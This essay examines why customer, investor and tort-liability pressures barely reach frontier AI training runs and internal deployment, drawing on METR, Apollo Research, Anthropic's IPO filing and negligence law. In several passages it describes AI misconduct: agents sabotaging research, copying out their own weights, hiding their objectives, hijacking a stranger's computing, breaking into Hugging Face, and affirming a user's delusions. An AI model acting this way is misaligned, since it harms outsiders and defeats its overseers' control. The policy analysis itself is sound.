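# Why market and liability incentives do not reach AI training runs and internal deployment

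## The argument that consequences begin at release

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Like other companies, they face private pressure from customers, investors, staff and business partners, who can reward or punish their conduct, and from people they wrongfully injure, who can sue them for compensation under tort law. Some writers on AI policy expect much of developers' caution to come from these pressures.

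Critics object that market and liability pressures begin at release, when a company lets outsiders use or download a model. Customers cannot abandon a model they have never used, and hardly anyone can sue over a computation inside a data centre. This gap matters, they argue, because some of the danger begins months earlier, while the company is still training the model, testing it and using it for its own research.

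### From pretraining to release

Development starts with pretraining. The developer's computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, until it predicts that text well. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview lists web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as sources. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage. A website's owner can tell that Anthropic's crawler has visited, but can infer from that only that the company is gathering data. Secrecy also has commercial value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early news of a pretraining run as sensitive information that a competitor could use.

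Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour whatever behaviour earned a high score. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training and may keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and does not refuse harmful requests. A few outsiders see the model's output at this stage. Anthropic uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to choose between answers, check them for safety and try to provoke bad ones. These workers presumably see only samples and little of what the whole system can do.

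Testing brings in better-informed outsiders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government bodies, which assessed its skill at cyberattacks, the risk of losing control of it, its usefulness for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its capacity for harmful manipulation. These testers can warn the developer, but they are not customers who could stop buying.

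Internal deployment means that only the company uses the model. Staff may have it write code, run experiments or generate training data for its successor. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that this exclusive use can be temporary or last for the model's entire life. Most of what the public learns about it comes from the developer, usually afterwards. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, repeat the judgement of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments".

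Outside access has widened a little since then. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the assessors access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the assessors also received unpublished information about how the companies used those models. California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A few people outside the companies therefore have some information about models before release, but most buyers and potential plaintiffs do not.

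Release comes last, and it can be partial. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity and withheld it from general sale, but made its system card public.

Training, internal deployment and release overlap in practice. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, for provisional internal use during late-stage training. Internal use can also continue after release. Charnock and colleagues reject the usual definition of internal deployment, which covers only models used exclusively inside a company, because it leaves out models that do sensitive work there and are also sold outside. Delaney and colleagues likewise count public models as internally deployed when staff run them with extra capabilities or weaker safety filters. This complicates the argument that market pressure begins at release.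 A company can sell a well-guarded version of a model and run a less guarded one in-house, and customers learn little about the second from using the first.

### How long models stay inside

Mythos Preview has the best-documented recent interval between internal use and public announcement. Delaney and colleagues report that it was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. This interval does not include the training that came before.

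OpenAI waited longer to release GPT-4, about six months. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes those months as time for safety research, risk assessment and iteration, so the delay was at least partly a precaution. A long interval doesn't prove neglect, but it does extend the time in which a capable model exists and the public cannot examine it.

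There is little evidence on how long other models were used internally before release. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the internal period has shortened, and cite three weeks of safety testing for GPT-5. But three weeks is how long METR had access before the public did, and they acknowledge in a footnote that OpenAI may have tested the model for longer, so the figure cannot establish a trend. Pistillo collects passages from system cards showing that Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before release, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5, but the passages give no durations.

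There are reasons to expect longer intervals before release in future, and a model that is never released would spend its whole life inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argues that a company might earn more by using a model that can do AI researchers' work than by selling it, and that selling it would give rivals the same advantage. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release, though the sample is small and the answers are guesses. One interviewee described a middle course in which a company keeps its large base model and sells cheaper models trained to imitate it.

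### What the normal-technology view says

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying largely on ordinary institutions. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to unfold over decades.

They locate risk in deployment because of how they think technologies spread. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the slow process by which people and organisations come to rely on those products. In their view, a better method has little effect on the world until somebody applies it, and this happens late in high-stakes fields. They also doubt that anyone can find the important faults in advance. They cite, for example, a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two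 thirds of the cases in hospitals. They conclude that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development".

The word "primarily" allows for exceptions, and "deployment" is broader than release. A company that uses a model to work on its own code has deployed it in the ordinary sense, so the essay's sentence does not classify internal use as safe. The sentence conflicts more directly with the claim that training runs are dangerous in themselves.

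Narayanan and Kapoor place the main responsibility for accidents on developers and deployers. They write that market forces will supply an adequate incentive "in many cases" and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. Their chief example is self-driving cars, an industry in which they believe safety helped companies succeed. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively, had worse results and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they left open how much its attitude to safety would hurt it.

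The example only partly supports their argument. By their own account, Cruise declined in large part because a regulator took away its licence. These companies also ran their cars on public streets, where other people can see a crash. The case shows that companies can suffer for visible failures, but it does not show what happens when a failure occurs inside a company's own computers.

The essay concedes much of this in other industries. It lists garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as places where companies competed by neglecting safety, because others bore the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it. The remedies it names include standards, inspections, liability and labelling. Aviation regulators now hold AI to existing safety standards and can penalise airlines and manufacturers that fall short. The essay's example of failure is social media,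 where market forces were arguably insufficient and regulators moved slowly. People can readily trace a transport accident to a product, which damages the maker's reputation at once, whereas researchers still dispute which harms come from a recommendation algorithm.

Their support for liability is also qualified. Following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, they think it suits AI better than trying to assess or prevent risks in advance, but they acknowledge that causation is uncertain and that lawsuits may discourage useful development. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, including the theft of a proprietary model's weights. They approve of regulators' focus on use over development, with an exception for transparency requirements, and favour protecting whistleblowers.

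Narayanan and Kapoor argue here that less is at stake during training runs than after release, without saying that customers or courts supervise those runs. A critic who says they believe markets and lawsuits already cover the whole life of a model is attacking a stronger claim than theirs.

### The reply from METR and Apollo Research

The main reply, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), predates the essay. METR criticized the practice, common in developers' safety policies, of concentrating tests just before public release. It observed that this practice suits cars, children's toys and medical devices, whose main risks fall on the consumer. A powerful model differs because merely possessing it, or using it in-house, can create externalities, which are harms to people outside the company and its contracts.

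METR named three risks that a model can pose before release. Thieves could copy the weights and use the model to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse it. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could pursue goals nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company, possibly while training was still under way. METR noted that a company can stop using a model or withdraw it from sale, but once the weights exist, they could still be stolen even if all training stops. METR still considered tests before release necessary, but it also wanted companies to test earlier, improve security and internal monitoring, and disclose how they manage these risks.

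METR's post is about where the danger lies and contains little about incentives. Apollo Research addressed incentives in April 2025, the same month as the essay, but did not respond to it. Stix and colleagues wrote that a developer has good reason to make a model safe and reliable before wide release, since this improves its reputation and makes the product more useful to customers, but that these "incentives are weaker for internal deployment". They added that safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so staff who want the most capable tool may prefer a version with fewer of them, and the company may then discover the model's faults by using it.

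They called their comparison of internal and external systems speculative because outsiders had so little evidence. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview has since provided some, and it is mixed. The company reports that it found problems in its own safety processes after it had begun using the model internally. It also reports that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before widespread internal use, to check that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. No customer was waiting for that review, but a company needs no outside pressure to protect its own systems, whereas METR was concerned about harm to everyone else.

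### The argument in four premises

Put together, these strands give an argument that neither METR nor Apollo Research set out in full:

1. Market pressure needs a product that outsiders can observe.
2. Liability needs an injury, a plaintiff and proof.
3. Serious risks arise before release.
4. Nothing else before release supplies equal pressure.

The argument has a strong version, that companies face no pressure before release, and a weak version, that they face too little. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and reduces the expected harm to outsiders by *H*. Society gains from it whenever *C* is less than *H*. If the company bears only a share *s* of that harm, through lost business, damages or any other route, the company gains financially only when *C* is less than *s* × *H*. In the strong version, *s* is zero before release, while in the weak version it is positive but so small that companies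 skip precautions worth taking. For example, if a precaution costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, the company loses money by taking it whenever *s* is below one tenth.

A single real case of pressure before release is enough to refute the strong conclusion, that there is none. Negligence law provides for such a case, because a developer can be liable for harm caused by carelessness without having sold anything. The weak conclusion, that the pressure is weaker before release, is harder to refute or prove because it depends on how large the pressure is. Apollo Research used the word "weaker", which fits only the weak conclusion.

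Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree with premise 3. If little can go wrong before people outside the company rely on a model, the share of harm that the company bears in that period hardly matters. Their view also bears on premise 4, since they want regulation to fill gaps that markets leave. But their social media example supports the critics on premises 1 and 2, because it shows market and liability pressure weakening even after release when nobody can trace the harm.

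Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. Premise 3 says that an unreleased model can cause serious harm. But if that harm falls on an identifiable outsider, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the injury and the plaintiff that premise 2 requires may both exist. The argument is therefore strongest for harms that stay hidden, surface years later in a successor model, or are too large for any company to pay for.

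## Market pressure when there is no product

Market pressure works on a careless company when outsiders learn of a fault, trace it to the company, and withdraw something the company wants, such as their business. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain that buyers who know how safe a product is, and who care, will refuse a dangerous one or pay less for it. They may learn of the danger before release or from the harm that follows. The company's reputation also suffers, so a company that expects to deal with the same customers for years has reason to be careful.

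If a released chatbot that writes code starts deleting its users' files, the users notice quickly and complain in public. Researchers reproduce the fault, journalists report it, and rival companies mention it. The product carries the developer's name and a version number, so it is clear whom to blame. Subscribers cancel, and business customers move to a competitor.

Suppose a developer uses a model only in-house, to prepare training data for its next model, and some of that data is faulty in a way that will make the next model less safe. No user complains, because there are no users outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that a released system produces: its arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Internal deployment produces none of these, and outsiders learn only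 what the company decides to tell them. Internal models also change more freely. Customers want stable versions of a product, which gives outsiders something fixed to examine, whereas a company can retrain an in-house model or connect it to new tools at any time.

The fault is also hard to trace. If it appears a year later in the successor, users will blame the successor, and even the developer may not know where it came from.

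An internal model has no customers of its own, but its developer usually does, and they can cancel their subscriptions to its other products. Market pressure therefore fails mainly because outsiders don't know what happened inside the company. A disclosure, a leak or a visible accident can restore that pressure, at least for a company that sells products.

Releasing a product only partly solves the information problem. Askell and colleagues point out that consumers cannot directly judge the safety of aviation software, and they expect the same to be true of complex AI models. Buyers can wait for accidents to reveal which products are dangerous, but that is a poor method if one accident could be catastrophic.

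### What buyers would not pay for

Even well-informed buyers would demand too little precaution, because they pay for performance and bear little of the risk that a training run creates for everyone else. Suppose everyone knows that the $10 million precaution from earlier prevents $100 million of expected harm. If the developer's customers expected to suffer 2 percent of that harm, the precaution would be worth only $2 million to them, and they would rationally refuse to pay the other $8 million.

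This externality problem also exists in ordinary product markets. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A brake failure can kill a pedestrian who had no part in the sale, but drivers want good brakes for their own safety, which gives the manufacturer some reason to protect pedestrians too. With a training run, the buyer's interest can have almost no overlap with the public's. A customer who wants a chatbot to draft contracts loses little if the developer trained it on poorly secured computers, unless someone also steals the customer's data.

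Askell and colleagues add that some AI harms are diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, and that future generations cannot punish today's companies. They also note that a company has some reason to avoid a disaster large enough to hurt both itself and its customers, though it may still give that disaster too little weight.

Their analysis mostly assumes that companies care only about profit, which they describe as a worst case and do not believe is true. Founders, investors and employees can value other people's safety for its own sake. This concern may close some of the gap in incentives, but it competes with strong commercial reasons to move quickly.

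### Why competition rewards early internal use

Askell and colleagues describe how a race can erode precautions that every company in it would prefer to keep. Several companies are working on similar systems, and each would much rather finish first than second. Testing and security take time, so a company that cuts them improves its expected ranking and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others reason to cut as well. The companies end up ranked roughly as they would have been if all of them had been careful, but their systems are more dangerous.

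In a made-up example, two competing companies each gain 3 if both keep up their safety work. If only one cuts that work, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. If both cut it, each gains 2. Each company therefore gains 1 more by cutting, whatever its rival does, but both would be better off if neither cut.

Internal use makes winning this race more valuable. The first company to sell a product can gain patents, scarce staff and customers who find it a nuisance to switch, while the first to use a strong research model can build its next model faster, and that model may then speed up the one after it. Kwon and Casper argue that such compounding gains push companies to accept greater security risks. They have in mind precautions such as isolating development computers from the internet, strictly limiting who can reach the model, and monitoring for hostile insiders, all of which cost money and slow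 the work.

There is some evidence that AI companies benefit from using their own models internally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The figure is self-reported, and code volume is a crude measure of research progress, but a rival that saw it would hardly want to wait for a public release before using its own best model.

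Anthropic made the competitive argument to investors in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading by the newsletter writer thezvi, concludes that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* relays TechCrunch's account of an amended filing, in which Anthropic warned that its use of AI in research could make model development outpace its ability to build and test safety measures. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away.

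On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. A company in the race described above would behave this way even if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down.

Anthropic's contracts also make it expensive to delay a release. The company has committed to spending around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If the company held back a model for six months of extra testing, it would still have to pay those costs.

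The race argument depends on an advantage to being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They think the most plausible reason drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, despite their incentive to hurry, is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failure. Competition is therefore most dangerous where these other pressures are weak, and critics say they are weak in the period before release.

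### Losses that fall on the developer itself

A developer that uses a bad model in-house is the first to suffer from it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will be the main thing keeping people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They accept that companies will be tempted to remove slow human checks, but expect the resulting loss of control to deter them.

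This reasoning applies well to internal use, where the developer is in effect its own customer. Its engineers work with the model every day, know exactly which model it is, and can stop using it when it spoils their work. They have the information that outside customers lack, and the company doesn't need a lawsuit or boycott to make it care about its own research.

Anthropic describes such losses in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine its research, including its safety research, and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or the training of future models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warns that models could pass flaws on to their successors and that these flaws would be hard to find or repair. Corrupted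 training is a serious commercial threat to a company whose value depends on its next model.

Developers face some financial pressure even before they release a model. They have selfish reasons to test it before giving it access to their code, to monitor what it does there, and to protect its weights from theft.

A developer's self-interest, though, only guards against losses that reach the company. If an agent completes a research task by secretly using computing power it hijacked from a stranger, the developer gets its result while the stranger pays for the computing. If nobody finds out, the developer's internal users may even be satisfied.

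The developer can also misjudge its own model. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they behave may decline as a result. A company that underestimates a danger will spend too little on preventing it, even when it would bear the whole loss.

### Investors and lenders

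Investors can ask about things that customers never see, and a company offering shares must answer some of their questions in public. Anthropic's prospectus is a recent example. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counts risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's.

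The length of the risk list proves little by itself. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. But this list contains real information about the period before release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, besides warning about internal use, the list cites recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously. A commentary on the industry news site The State of AI says risk factors differ from a company's usual talk about danger because management can be legally liable for what it tells investors. The filing is public, so customers and journalists can use it too.

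Whether investors then reward caution depends on how they value risk. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, who are hopeful about market pressure, use a standard formula:

*RAV* = *E*(*X*) − *λ* × *σ*(*X*)

Here *RAV* is the risk-adjusted value of an investment, *E*(*X*) is its expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose an AI project has an expected return of $100 million and a *σ* of $40 million, and a safety programme would cost $5 million and halve *σ*. A cautious investor with a *λ* of 0.5 would value the project at $80 million without the programme and $85 million with it, and so would pay for the programme. An eager investor with a *λ* of 0.1 would value the project at $96 million without the programme and $93 million with it, and so would not.

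Moreira Tomei and colleagues observe that *λ* is low during periods of AI hype. They add that *E*(*X*) is the investor's private return, which excludes harm to other people unless it becomes a cost through, for example, a fine or a lawsuit. Investors can therefore push a company to avoid accidents that would lower its profits, but they have little financial reason to care about other accidents.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, finds the same limit in the prospectus, which lists catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as risks to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else, partly because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Delaware law already requires such companies to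 report periodically on how they have served the people they affect, but he considers Anthropic's reports stronger on effort than on results.

Investors did not seem frightened by what they read. CBS News reported that the market was expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money for a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. Investors may have ignored the risk, or they may have thought the possible profits large enough to justify it, but the result for the public is much the same.

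New shareholders will also have little say in how Anthropic behaves. According to thezvi, the founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues. Worried shareholders can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders on these matters. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, so temporarily losing investors' goodwill would not have stopped its work. It will, however, need far more money to meet its long-term commitments.

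Lenders don't share in the profits if a gamble succeeds, which may make them more cautious than shareholders, but they have no reason to charge for the risk that AI kills everyone, since shares and bonds would then perform identically, as thezvi points out. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and thezvi estimates that its junior debt yields around 8.5 percent. The rating reflects the overall chance of repayment, so it doesn't show how much lenders charge for unsafe conduct.

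### Cloud suppliers and business customers

Cloud companies have unusual power over AI developers because training runs need computers. In principle, Amazon or Google could refuse to rent computers to a developer with poor security. They also know roughly how much computing a developer uses, long before the public hears of a new model.

Anthropic's computing suppliers could become a strong check on its training runs, but at present they profit from them. Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing whether or not it uses it, and its suppliers want to sell it more in future. Google and Amazon also hold shares in the company. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has warned investors that its cloud providers might favour their own competing models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, none of which would be a penalty for unsafe conduct.

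Business customers are better placed than ordinary users to ask questions before they buy. They can demand security audits or write conditions into a contract, and insurers can impose similar conditions. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to companies adopting AI, which gives developers a reason to offer reassurance. To keep up sales, some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, or promises to cover their losses. An indemnity protects the customer who negotiated it, but someone with no contract benefits only if the promise makes the developer more careful in general.

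The US Department of War is the clearest case of a large customer leaving. It fell out with Anthropic over military use of Claude, after the company refused to give the government permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By June 2026, the department said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Nolan writes that Anthropic has since warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections because of the dispute.

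This shows that customers can punish a developer for its policies as well as for a faulty product, and that Anthropic takes the threat seriously. But the customer here was punishing the company for imposing a restriction. Market pressure makes a company do what its customers want, and some customers want fewer safeguards.

AI developers also share a reputation. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic warned that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring a public backlash or sweeping regulation. The prospect of a backlash would give developers a reason to watch one another. But sharing the damage would also weaken the reward for being careful, because rivals would bear part of the harm from a careless company's failure, and a careful company could lose customers through no fault of its own.

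### Staff

Employees are the only people in the market who can see internal models directly. They can spot faults long before release and know which team caused them, and they can withdraw labour that is hard to replace. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the previous year, according to thezvi. Losing a few of the best researchers could hurt such a company more than losing many subscribers.

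Some staff do speak out. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising models too capable for people to check unaided), said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. He named commercial pressure as one reason companies continue anyway. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The State of AI says he had joined earlier that year for its reputation for safety, and that he told the Wall Street Journal its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

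Coxon's case supports both sides. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it recruit him, and it lost him when he became disillusioned, so its conduct before release harmed it in the labour market. But by his own account, the pressure from competitors was stronger. One resignation also cannot show that a company changed its behaviour. Staff who leave can no longer observe the models, and those who stay may keep quiet to protect their careers.

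### How large the reaction might be

Economists often use event studies to measure the cost to a company of bad news, such as a security breach. They estimate how the company's shares would have moved around the day of the announcement, given the movement of the whole stock market, and attribute the difference from the actual movement to the news. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing to list their shares in October 2026, so they had no daily share price from which to measure the effect of that summer's incidents. Google and Meta are listed, but their large advertising businesses would make the effect of an AI incident hard to isolate.

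Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, give a rough substitute. According to thezvi, they marked Anthropic down by about 4 percent on news of its third-quarter revenue, after growth slowed to 45 percent over three months. The explanations thezvi gives are mostly commercial. The main one is that Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality, though customers also worried about how long the company kept their data. The episode suggests that customers focus on features of the product that they can observe or that affect them directly, but it gives no estimate of what an unsafe training run would cost.

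Results from breaches in other industries would apply only partly to AI developers. When thieves steal card numbers from a shop, the victims are the shop's customers, who have a personal reason to leave. If thieves steal a model's weights, most of the victims may be strangers who never bought anything from the developer, in which case a figure from retail would overstate how strongly customers respond. The figure could also understate the response, because businesses trust AI developers with confidential documents and give the developers' agents access to internal systems. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who lists damage to business customers' trust among the ways a safety failure could hurt investors, along with legal liability and higher security costs.

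Askell and colleagues acknowledge that even in ordinary industries, the link between safety failures and reputation is less simple than the theory suggests. An AI developer would probably lose much more business from a theft that also exposed customers' files than from one that took only the weights, even if the stolen weights were far more dangerous to the public.

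## Tort liability when nothing has been sold

People who never bought anything from a developer cannot take their business elsewhere, but they may be able to sue if its model injures them. In the United States, the rules for such suits come mostly from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarises those decisions in reference works called Restatements. Courts often follow the Restatements but do not have to.

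In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. He also thinks it is the only kind that covers the main ways an unreleased model could hurt people, unless courts change the other rules substantially.

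### Why products liability waits for distribution

Products liability would appeal to an injured person because some of its rules require no proof of carelessness. Courts developed it partly because someone hurt by an exploding bottle would struggle to find out what went wrong in the factory. Someone hurt by a model that has never left its developer's data centre would find it even harder to investigate.

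Section 1 of the Restatement on products liability covers only businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The plaintiff must show that the business sold or distributed a defective product and that the defect caused the harm. Even if a model behaves badly, a developer that keeps it on its own servers has not sold or distributed it.

Under section 20 of the same Restatement, a company that gives products away to promote its other business can be a distributor, so a developer that posts weights online to attract customers may qualify. Some courts have also applied products liability to leased goods. Ramakrishnan points out that the defendants in such cases all belonged to a chain of distribution and had a commercial motive. A developer that uses its own model in-house has not put it into such a chain.

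Courts could extend the rule to internal use, but he warns of side effects. Products liability generally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. If courts dropped the requirement of a commercial motive, a hobbyist who downloaded a free model and built a small application on it could owe damages for a fault in the model itself. Judges could exempt such hobbyists, but each exemption would make the law harder to predict.

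Courts also have not settled whether software is a product or a service. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was a product, and a federal trial court in Florida reached the same view of a chatbot from Character Technologies. In 2023 a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products. A clear answer would matter a great deal to users of released chatbots, but very little to someone harmed by a model that only people inside the company could use.

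The boundary is hard to draw when internal and released models work together. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that uses one model in-house to monitor all its other models for misuse. The monitor misses a user who is preparing a cyberattack with a public chatbot. If the monitor counts as a component of the chatbot, products liability may apply. But it is hard to call the monitor part of a product the company has sold if it runs separately, also monitors internal models and sends nothing back to the chatbot. The victims' rights would then depend on how the company's engineers had connected two pieces of software. In a negligence case, the court could instead ask whether the company had monitored its models with reasonable care.

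Even where products liability applies, courts tend to judge a product's danger by what its buyers expect. In 1998 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer by people injured when a criminal turned its fertiliser into a weapon, partly because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. If a model has no buyers, a court has no buyer expectations to consult, and even if it had buyers, most of the people at risk from it would be bystanders.

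### What negligence requires

A negligence plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. Under section 7 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm "ordinarily has a duty to exercise reasonable care". A company that stores explosives owes that duty to its neighbours even if it never sells any.

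Courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. This is the earlier comparison between *C* and *H*, so a company that skipped the $10 million precaution would probably have been careless, even if its customers would have paid little for it. Negligence law can therefore raise *s*, the company's share of the harm, when the company has sold nothing.

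A developer cannot excuse weak precautions simply by showing that its rivals' are just as weak. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for want of one. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, already have legal force. This slightly overstates their effect, because a court may treat such a standard as evidence of what a reasonable developer does but does not have to, and a company that follows the standard can still lose.

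### Four injuries without a sale

Ramakrishnan tests the two bodies of law on situations in which a developer has sold nothing and someone outside the company gets hurt.

In one scenario, a developer stores a dangerous model's weights without adequate protection against its own staff. An insider steals them and uses the model to kill many people. Products liability does not apply, because theft is not distribution. In a negligence suit, the victims would argue that a reasonable company would have restricted access to the weights or noticed someone copying them.

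The developer's obvious defense is that the thief did the killing. Courts sometimes refuse, for reasons of policy or fairness, to hold one person liable for another's crime. But they often allow the claim when the criminal took something dangerous from the defendant and the harm was severe and easy to foresee, as Florida's Supreme Court did in a case about stolen anthrax. One reason, given in the Restatement, is that a defendant cannot use a crime as an excuse when the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

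Weights can also be stolen in transit. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer physically sending a model to a government agency for classified testing without proper precautions, and a foreign adversary intercepting it and using it to kill people. As a real example of such a transfer, he cites a Vox report that OpenAI representatives, accompanied by armed security, carried a model's weights in locked metal briefcases to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. In his view, sending a model to a government for testing is not commercial distribution, but the developer must still take reasonable care in transporting it.

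His third developer considers its model too dangerous to release in any form and gives a copy to one trusted organisation for testing. A malicious insider there, whom the developer would have discovered through proper enquiries, steals the model and does harm with it. The developer is at fault for choosing the tester carelessly. Liability of this kind gives developers a reason to refuse outside testing, which is one of the few checks on an unreleased model. A developer could reduce the risk without refusing testers by letting them use the model on the developer's own computers, though that limits some kinds of research.

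In the last situation, which involves no theft, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent. The model chats with people on message boards and tries to interest them in the company's other chatbots. One of them has psychotic delusions about his brother. The model tells him that he is right, and he attacks his brother.

The developer sells chatbots, but it has neither sold nor distributed the model that caused the injury. The brother is not a customer and may never have heard of the company. He can still sue for negligence if the danger was foreseeable, which seems likely now that plaintiffs have made similar allegations about OpenAI's public chatbot. He would have to show that the developer failed to test or supervise its sales agent properly. Ramakrishnan proposes developing the law so that a jury could infer carelessness from such egregious behaviour alone, which would help the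 brother considerably.

These examples defeat the strong version of the critics' argument, because liability requires an injured person but not a customer.

### Where the duty of care runs out

All the victims in those examples suffered physical injury. If the sales agent had instead tricked a stranger out of his savings, the stranger might have no negligence claim, because American courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss or emotional distress only in limited circumstances. He could not easily sue the developer for fraud either, because the developer never meant to deceive him. He also cannot sue the model, because it is not a legal person.

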